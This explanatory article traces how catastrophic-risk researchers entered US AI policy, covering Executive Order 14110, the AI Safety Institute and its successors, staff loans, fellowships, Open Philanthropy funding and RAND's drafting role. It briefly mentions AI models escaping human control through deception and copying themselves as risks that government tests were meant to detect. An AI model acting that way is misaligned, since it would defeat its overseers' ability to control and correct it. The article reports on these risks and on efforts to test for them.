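# Catastrophic-risk experts in the US federal government, from Executive Order 14110 to CAISI

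## The experts, the agencies and the powers involved

From 2023 on, researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence played an unusual role in US government policy. Some of them helped shape Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. Several of the researchers took jobs at the institute. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the institute continued, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since autumn 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

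### Who the experts are

Catastrophic-risk experts are researchers and officials whose work centers on severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI. They mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes the harms that worry them in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition included three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the search for software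 flaws to mount powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Loss of control probably sounds the strangest of these risks to an outsider, but much of the field began with it. Work on it is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Paul Christiano, whom Commerce named the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, is a clear example of an expert with this background. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, pioneered a method of training models on human feedback, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test companies' models from outside. Other catastrophic-risk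 experts come from biosecurity or computer security, and some of them think an AI is unlikely to escape its controls. These experts all worry about harm on a similar scale, but there is little agreement among them on how it would happen.

Funding and personal ties connect some of the people and organizations in this field. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk given after about ten months as a senior adviser at the institute, Reich (2025) described a cluster of small safety organizations around Berkeley with formal or informal links to Open Philanthropy and to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for much AI-risk research and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes preventing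 catastrophes. Many catastrophic-risk experts have no connection to either.

Researchers who concentrate on bias, privacy and labor study harms that AI systems already cause, such as a hiring tool that screens out qualified applicants or software that puts names back on supposedly anonymous data. Often the system is older and narrower than a frontier model, and the evidence is a documented case or an audit of past decisions. Catastrophic-risk researchers rely more on forecasts and on tests of what a model could do in the wrong hands. The two groups disagree mostly about priorities, which mattered in practice because the government was short of technical staff. Some researchers on bias and labor argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and that it flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. The usual reply is that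 nobody can wait for a documented catastrophe before preparing for one.

Biden's order addressed the concerns of both sides. Its policy section has separate principles on safety and security, workers, civil rights, and privacy. Its definition of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, covers discriminatory outputs as well as misuse.

The groups also shared members. Mark Latonero, the institute's head of international engagement, had been a consultant to the United Nations human rights office, and Reich had directed Stanford's ethics center. Many officials belonged to neither group. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, was a lawyer on the White House economic staff. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly's work on the order had been to promote competition,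 protect privacy and support workers and consumers. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a career NIST scientist. Judging by the department's biographies, Christiano was the only one of the seven leaders Commerce had named by April 2024 who had built a career on catastrophic risk.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has legal effect only if it rests on one of the president's powers, according to *Executive Orders*, an introduction by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Some of those powers come from the Constitution, such as the president's power as commander in chief, which Harry Truman used to desegregate the military in 1948. Congress grants others by statute. An order within these powers has the force of law. It is also quick, because the president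 need not wait for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to finish writing a regulation, as the Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out.

Most of the 2023 order relied on the president's power to direct his subordinates. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and to start work on tests for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The part that applied to private companies, a duty to report on very large models, needed a statutory basis, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, so its commands did not apply to them.

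A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. This constrained the institute from the start, because Congress had neither authorized nor funded it. Reich recalled that Commerce set up the team with "couch change" left in the department's budget. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up voluntary government checks of models with advanced hacking abilities, faces the same limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 money for the clearinghouse it is supposed to form on AI-related software flaws.

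A president also cannot bind a successor. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. Congress can also cancel an order. In 1992 it declared that a presidential order for a fetal tissue bank "shall not have any legal effect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What is an executive order?* (2025). Some orders fail. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, but it was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in 2024.

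Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it, though. NIST works under its own statutes, which the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology NIST* lists, so an office that Commerce had set up inside it could exist without the 2023 order, provided the commerce secretary was willing to keep it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues for a permanent agency that Congress authorizes in statute, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff.

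### Why NIST

NIST has kept the national standards of measurement since 1901 and has told Congress that it is a non-regulatory agency. Its scientists measure things and help industry agree on standards, which companies can adopt or ignore. It cannot fine a company, license a product or delay a release. Before the AI Safety Institute existed, NIST's best-known work on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide whose development Tabassi led.

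Kelly made the case for testing models at NIST in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Kelly argued that the institute did not regulate because frontier models were so new and changed so fast that it had to be nimble. Nobody yet knew how to test these models well, so Kelly thought the same people should do the research, run the tests and write the guidance, with each task informing the others. NIST had long combined science and standards in this way. The institute could also draw on other agencies' knowledge, including that of the intelligence agencies on cyberattacks and the Department of Energy on biological risks. Regulators with their own powers already covered older uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions.

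All of this depended on companies agreeing to cooperate. Reich thought this was an easy bargain for them because outside tests let a company say that outsiders had checked its work and offered some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. Those benefits explain why a developer would let government testers in, but they explain less about what it does when the testers find something unwelcome two weeks before a launch. Reich worried instead that the public would mistake a test by the institute for a certificate of safety, even though its staff checked only a narrow set of national-security risks.

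The choice also fitted what Biden could do alone, since only Congress can create a new regulator with power to license or block models. Commerce already had a bureau that writes binding rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The reporting duty went there, so the department could require some disclosure through that bureau while the institute tested models with companies' consent. Neither was strong in mid-2024. Communications Daily (2024) noted that the reporting rules were not final and that the institute could only encourage companies to show what was "under the hood".

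Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the design. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick in May 2025 describing a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and adding, "we're not going to regulate it". The cost became plainer a year later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credited the center with some of the best technical talent in Washington and observed that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had any legal duty to listen to it. (Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.)

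### The White House offices

Three offices close to the president recur in this history. The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, brings together the president's senior advisers on defense and foreign affairs, and its staff coordinates the military and intelligence agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, created in 1976, advises on research and technology. Arati Prabhakar, a former head of NIST, directed it under Biden, and Michael Kratsios was its director in October 2026 (Gregory, 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). The National Cyber Director, the newest of the three, is a post Congress created in 2021 to coordinate the defense of government and private networks. Sean Cairncross holds the post under Trump. The National Economic Council also matters, mainly because Kelly came from it.

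The staff of these offices write the instructions, settle disputes between departments and talk to the president, but they don't run laboratories or test models. An agency like NIST sits several layers below them. Executive Order 14409 shows that influence had moved toward the National Cyber Director by 2026. Of the order's nine tasks listed by the Congressional Research Service, the director has a part in four, including the classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and so come up for early review. NIST has a part in one, which the Treasury leads.

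### The setting of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. AI had been a specialist subject, but within months members of Congress had tried it at home. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it along with hundreds of researchers. Their support made the concern hard to dismiss as a fringe view, although critics saw the statement as self-promotion. In July Biden announced voluntary safety and security commitments from leading American companies, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had helped to secure, according to the Department of Commerce (2023). In the published text, the companies promised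 internal and external security testing before release. Reich remembered the deal as stronger, with the government getting access to unreleased models to test whether they could help with weapons and cyberattacks or copy themselves unaided. The institute's first job was to turn that promise into tests.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
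- November 1, 2023: Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute during the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* records.
- February to April 2024: Commerce appoints Kelly, Christiano and the other leaders, and launches a consortium of outside organizations that soon has about 280 members.
- August 2024: The institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the order's first anniversary it has completed a pre-deployment evaluation, a test before public release, of one new model, the Department of Commerce reports.
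- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order on the first day of the new term.
- June 3, 2025: Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI and stay within NIST, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- April 2026: The White House removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns takes over as head of CAISI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409. The White House completes the resulting voluntary testing framework in August, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports, but in September it has still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
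- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes. On October 4 Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. By October 28 the center appears as CAISSI in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
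- December 2026: CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, according to NIST. Some federal agencies still say "AI", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found.

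## How researchers entered government: fellowships, loans of staff and grants

Researchers on catastrophic AI risk began joining or advising the federal government well before Biden signed the 2023 order. Some came on loan from universities, some were fellows paid by nonprofits, and others advised officials from think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded much of this work while its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held a stake in the AI company Anthropic. Together, the funding and the stake led to a political fight over personnel rules that had drawn little attention.

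### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow a person from a state or local government, a university, a federally funded research center or an approved nonprofit. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes the steps. Managers at the agency start the process. The person must have held a career job with the home employer for at least 90 days. The agency, employer and employee then agree in writing on duties, pay and supervision. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended for up to two more, and either organization can end it early. A nonprofit needs a one-time certification from a federal agency. OPM does not approve the loans or receive copies of the agreements.

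The agency and the home institution negotiate how to split the cost. The agency can cover all, some or none of it, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more. Nearly all borrowed staff are "detailees", who legally remain employees of the home institution while they work for the agency. They can lead a project, but they cannot rate or discipline federal employees.

The main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to detailees too. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), written by the then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explains how they work. Without a waiver, a detailee cannot take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the detailee's own finances or those of the home institution. The rule is looser for professors on leave, who can work on general policies that affect their university only as one of many.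 Federal employees normally may not take an outside salary for government work, but detailees may be paid by their home institution because the 1970 act allows it.

Two features of these rules matter for the later controversy. The law treats an employer's financial interests as the detailee's own, but Cusick does not mention the employer's donors when describing whose interests count. A detailee with improvised duties rather than an established post generally does not have to file the public financial disclosure that senior officials file, although the agency may require a confidential one.

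Ben Buchanan's move to the White House is the best-documented case. Buchanan taught at Georgetown University, wrote about cybersecurity and statecraft, and was a founding faculty fellow of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank, where he later directed the project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner obtained records of his move through a freedom-of-information request. Its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had just joined the White House himself, brought Buchanan in under the IPA to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

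So taxpayers, not CSET's donors, paid for Buchanan's time at the White House. He told the paper that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

### Horizon fellowships

In a fellowship, by contrast, the outside organization both finds the person and pays them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began as Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which took its first applications in 2021. Remco Zwetsloot, who had recruited staff for CSET, ran it. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that CSET had found technical people risky to hire because they knew nothing about policy, and that he had few programs to send them to.

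In the first round, outside advisers helped Open Philanthropy review applications. Fellows bound for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for eight weeks, then had two months to find a host. Those who did not find one left the program. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organization, mostly depending on what the host required. Horizon, which became a separate nonprofit in 2022, kept the same basic sequence. In 2023, most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Under the terms Opportunity Desk (2026) published, fellows choose which hosts to pursue, Horizon pays them, and the host supervises and directs all their work.

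The first cohort had 15 members and cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Senate offices. Open Philanthropy also published their biographies, which show varied backgrounds. Two members had worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study extinction risks. Michael Yang had researched algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had organized for the civil rights group Data for Black Lives.

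Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that by October 2023 Horizon fellows were working in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief partners on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

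Politico cited the IPA as the legal basis for these salaries, both in agencies and on Capitol Hill. The ethics rules that Cusick described cover the executive branch, and Congress has its own. Horizon's program also fits the IPA a little awkwardly. A borrowed employee must have worked for the lender for 90 days, but Horizon starts paying its fellows when the placement begins. That may be one reason some of the early money went through partner organizations. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan and says the program is not a means of changing careers, whereas Horizon's purpose is to help technical people start careers in public service.

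### Think tanks and Jason Matheny's career

Think-tank researchers report to their own managers, not to a government official. A donor gives the think tank a grant, and the think tank hires staff and chooses topics. The staff write reports, brief officials and testify. Conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees do not apply to them unless they take a government post, so the main safeguard is the think tank's own policy on donors.

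Matheny's career involved most of the institutions in this section. He worked in global health, then directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, and in January 2019 launched CSET with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes him as unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. One of the center's stated goals was to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community", so staff who moved into government were doing what the grant intended. The foundation also worried that CSET might attract regulation too early, which is hard to reconcile with later portrayals of it as set on regulating AI from the start.

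The same page says that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He did leave, in March 2021, and oversaw policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy until June 2022. The support grew anyway. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.9 million five months after he had gone. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.)

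Matheny then became chief executive of RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the government. The first of the RAND gifts below appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. All the gifts were for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Part of the money paid for a technology policy training program, so RAND was also preparing people for policy work.

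| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
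| May 2023 | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, graduate school, China research, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Same uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

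The published totals differ slightly. The CSET grants in the table add up to about $102 million, while the Washington Examiner gives $97 million. Politico put the biosecurity gift at $10 million and dated it to May 2023. CSET also had donors besides Open Philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for the CyberAI program, which Buchanan directed.

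Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million given to Horizon by 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest funder was Good Ventures, which made a single grant of $11.8 million in 2023. Zwetsloot had declined to tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. On these figures, the share was roughly two fifths, assuming that Good Ventures paid all of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

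### The conflict-of-interest charge

An October 2023 Politico article charged, as later critics did, that Open Philanthropy was paying people who helped write AI policy while it had close ties to companies that the policy would affect. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the program officer who investigated the CSET grant and recommended several of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of Congress's ethics office, thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source.

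Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that neither the foundation nor its donors and grantees were seeking profit. The OpenAI money had been a grant and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This is a strong answer to a charge of greed but a weaker one to Stretton's objection, which is about who should pay for staff in a senator's office and applies however generous the donor is.

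Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that it pursued no policy goals, did not send fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. The last claim seems inconsistent with the fellowship's early advertisements. In 2021 Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority.) In its call for the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Judging by the dates, the fellows whom Politico found in Congress came from those two rounds. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening even then, which may well be right, but the criterion was still the foundation's.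 It was also broad enough to admit Yang and Jackson.

Other critics, such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried less about the money than about lawmakers being distracted from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI law before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That's true for analysts, but it doesn't really answer Venkatasubramanian's point about how little time legislators have.

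These worries centered on licensing. Raji feared that only a few rich companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a licensing proposal to several outside policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was not final, and said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress, a few months before joining the trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed that role for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

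Levine argued that licensing would burden the richest developers most and leave smaller ones free, because they build less dangerous systems. This is true of a start-up that stays small, but much less so of one that wants to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it as "picking winners". Clark's opposition suggests that Open Philanthropy's network was not promoting licensing for the benefit of Anthropic's shareholders. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

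In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an official inquiry into the charge with letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the National Science Foundation. In the letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he noted that the White House had said agencies finished every task due within 180 days of the order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the work. He asked for every such person's name, title, office and duties, along with copies of the agreements, by July 15.

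Cruz himself listed other explanations for the puzzle, saying that agencies could have paused projects or given existing staff more to do. His letter gives no count of people on loan, yet he concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside". His evidence was mostly press reports about two donors, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. According to Cruz, the White House science office where Schmidt had funded people was working on the problem of algorithmic discrimination. Moskovitz's critics wanted Washington to put that problem first, so Cruz was treating rivals as a single lobby. He also named two officials who had worked for AI companies, including Paul Christiano at NIST, formerly of OpenAI, but their past jobs don't show who paid their salaries in government.

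Cruz's claim about secrecy had better support. OPM confirms that agencies need not send it their agreements, so there was no central list for anyone to check. Agencies must keep their own records, though, so Commerce could have answered. Cruz wrote that committee staff had already asked the department and received no reply.

The Washington Examiner applied the charge to Buchanan in April 2026. It argued that Matheny, who came from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, hired Buchanan from the same think tank, and that Buchanan then helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic supports. The timing weakens this argument, because Anthropic was only raising its first large investment when Buchanan joined the White House, and the company's letter defending export controls, which the Examiner cites, went to the Trump administration in 2025. Buchanan replied that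 he had followed every legal and ethics rule, that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner also acknowledged that donors often pick people who already agree with them.

### What the funding explains

That last point probably best summarizes Open Philanthropy's influence. The foundation backed Matheny because of what he already believed, and for two years it advertised for fellows who shared its priorities, so it had little need to tell any of them what to think. Evidence of control would be, for example, an instruction from the donor, or a fellow drafting something for the donor's benefit that the host had not wanted. Politico, Cruz and the Washington Examiner produced no such evidence. Several of the congressional offices told Politico that senators or senior staff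 directed the work, though Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

The selection of experts can still change policy. Staff in an office with one AI expert will tend to worry about whatever that expert worries about, and will hear first from people the expert knows. This is the strongest version of the criticism, and disclosing stock holdings would not address it.

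The offices accepted fellows because they were short of technical staff. In its notes on the 2022 fellowship, Open Philanthropy reported that TechCongress, an older program, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and that 100 offices had wanted the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019. Both figures predate Open Philanthropy's program and ChatGPT. Politico found that supporters and critics agreed the network grew largely because Washington lacked technical staff. OPM complains that agencies borrow too few staff for jobs that are hard to fill.

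The shortage explains why offices wanted experts, but so many of the available experts prioritized biosecurity and advanced AI mostly because Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for them. Raji told Politico that the groups working on civil rights and present-day harms were less organized and had less money. If another foundation had spent as much on experts in hiring algorithms, the same offices would presumably have taken them.

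In 2023 Zwetsloot said he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. He said government needed its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. Horizon was still recruiting in 2026, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Its notice on a Rutgers jobs board listed the White House, the Department of Commerce and the Department of War among the places that had taken its fellows.

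## Who shaped the 2023 executive order

White House staff ran the drafting of Executive Order 14110 from the spring of 2023 until Biden signed it on October 30. Cabinet departments, companies, civil rights groups and think tanks had chances to influence the text. Researchers at RAND, the think tank that Jason Matheny runs, contributed, and people have argued since about how much of the order came from them.

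The evidence varies a good deal in quality. Some claims are supported by a public record or a named person, and others come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many are only inferences, made because somebody proposed an idea and the order later contained something like it.

### The White House officials in charge

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him what AI could do, according to Levy's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN article from June 2023, describes a session in early April at which an aide had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. The two accounts may describe the same meeting.

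Jeff Zients, who had become chief of staff in February, pushed the work along, and his office steered it. Senior officials met two or three times a week. Diamond also names Prabhakar, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and national security adviser Jake Sullivan, whose team handled cybersecurity and talks with the G7 countries. Officials listed existing regulations that could apply to AI and looked for gaps. They at first expected to issue several executive orders, starting in the summer, but the main result was one very long order in the autumn.

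Biden took a close interest in the order himself. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report that his last meeting on the text ran 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. Reed told them that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. That experience led Biden to prioritize labeling AI-generated content, so the origin of this part of the order is clearer than most. Reed also recalled watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. He said it gave the president "plenty more to worry about". Reed was presumably half joking, but Biden could evidently come to fear runaway AI without a think tank's influence.

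Groups that cared most about present harms also had access to Biden. In June he met civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also met White House officials. Boak and O'Brien describe significant pressure from labor and civil rights groups.

Barack Obama also helped shape the order, at Biden's request. He joined conversations with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's*. An unnamed Obama aide told ABC News, in *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, that Obama had also consulted company leaders, advocates and academics.

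The agencies' contribution is harder to trace because the White House did not publish its drafts, so outsiders can't tell which department asked for which paragraph. The Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* notes that the order builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in 2022. Ben Buchanan's work at the White House is also hard to trace, and the Washington Examiner does not connect it with any particular section of the order.

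### Ideas already in circulation

Catastrophic-risk experts had spent months arguing that the government should keep track of the largest models. RAND's Jeff Alstott made an early version of this argument privately in April 2023, when he emailed policy groups a licensing proposal that he told them was "not a RAND report". Politico describes the proposal as a plan to persuade Congress to require licenses and so "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI.

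In July a large group of authors, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, requirements to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licenses. An appendix gave 10^26 operations of training compute as an example of a simple cutoff.

The leading companies' voluntary commitments came out the same month, and parts of the order followed them closely. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the White House wanted developers to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence events, or copy itself. Reich, the former adviser to the AI Safety Institute, remembered the July commitments as covering much the same dangers.

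Matheny published his own plan in the Washington Post in August. It called for oversight of hardware, training and deployment, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). He pointed out that Meta had been unable to remove a leaked version of its LLaMA model from the internet. Alstott (2023) presented the same three stages of oversight to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He said existing models could assist terrorists and other nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, but he cited no study. Senator Mitt Romney said afterward that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", Politico reported.

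Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* had already argued that the act could do a lot in AI. Matheny and Buchanan had both worked at CSET, but that doesn't establish that the paper influenced the order, since any government lawyer looking for a way to require reports from companies might have thought of the same statute.

Many versions of these ideas existed, so the resemblance of a clause in the order to any one of them is weak evidence of its source.

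### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had been heavily involved in the order, especially in Section 4, which covers safety and security and contains the reporting requirements. He had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting and discussed it with a colleague in Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy* dates the meeting to October and says an employee there worried that ties to Open Philanthropy could undermine RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity.

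A few days before Biden signed the order, apparently at that meeting, Matheny said that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Senator Ted Cruz cited the remark in a September 13, 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, also acknowledged that RAND staff had played a role in the drafting, according to CryptoRank. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him explaining that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers.

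How much RAND's researchers wrote is less certain. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, while RAND's spokesperson described only initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's stronger claim, that RAND helped draft the final documents, is probably a loose paraphrase of Politico. Nobody has published the drafts, so the claim that RAND proposed the reporting requirements depends on Politico's reporting, which relied on at least one anonymous source.

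That source, an AI researcher, made the sharpest criticism of RAND. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, quotes the researcher as saying that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping officials carry out their own priorities. In the researcher's view, RAND had stopped giving technical assistance and become an "influence operation".

In 2025 RAND gave a narrower account of its work. A spokesperson told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is consistent with what Matheny reportedly said in 2023, because he was talking about RAND's help and not his own. It's still slightly odd to stress that he had no role, since he had discretion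 over the Open Philanthropy grants for AI work and had published his own plan for regulating AI in August 2023.

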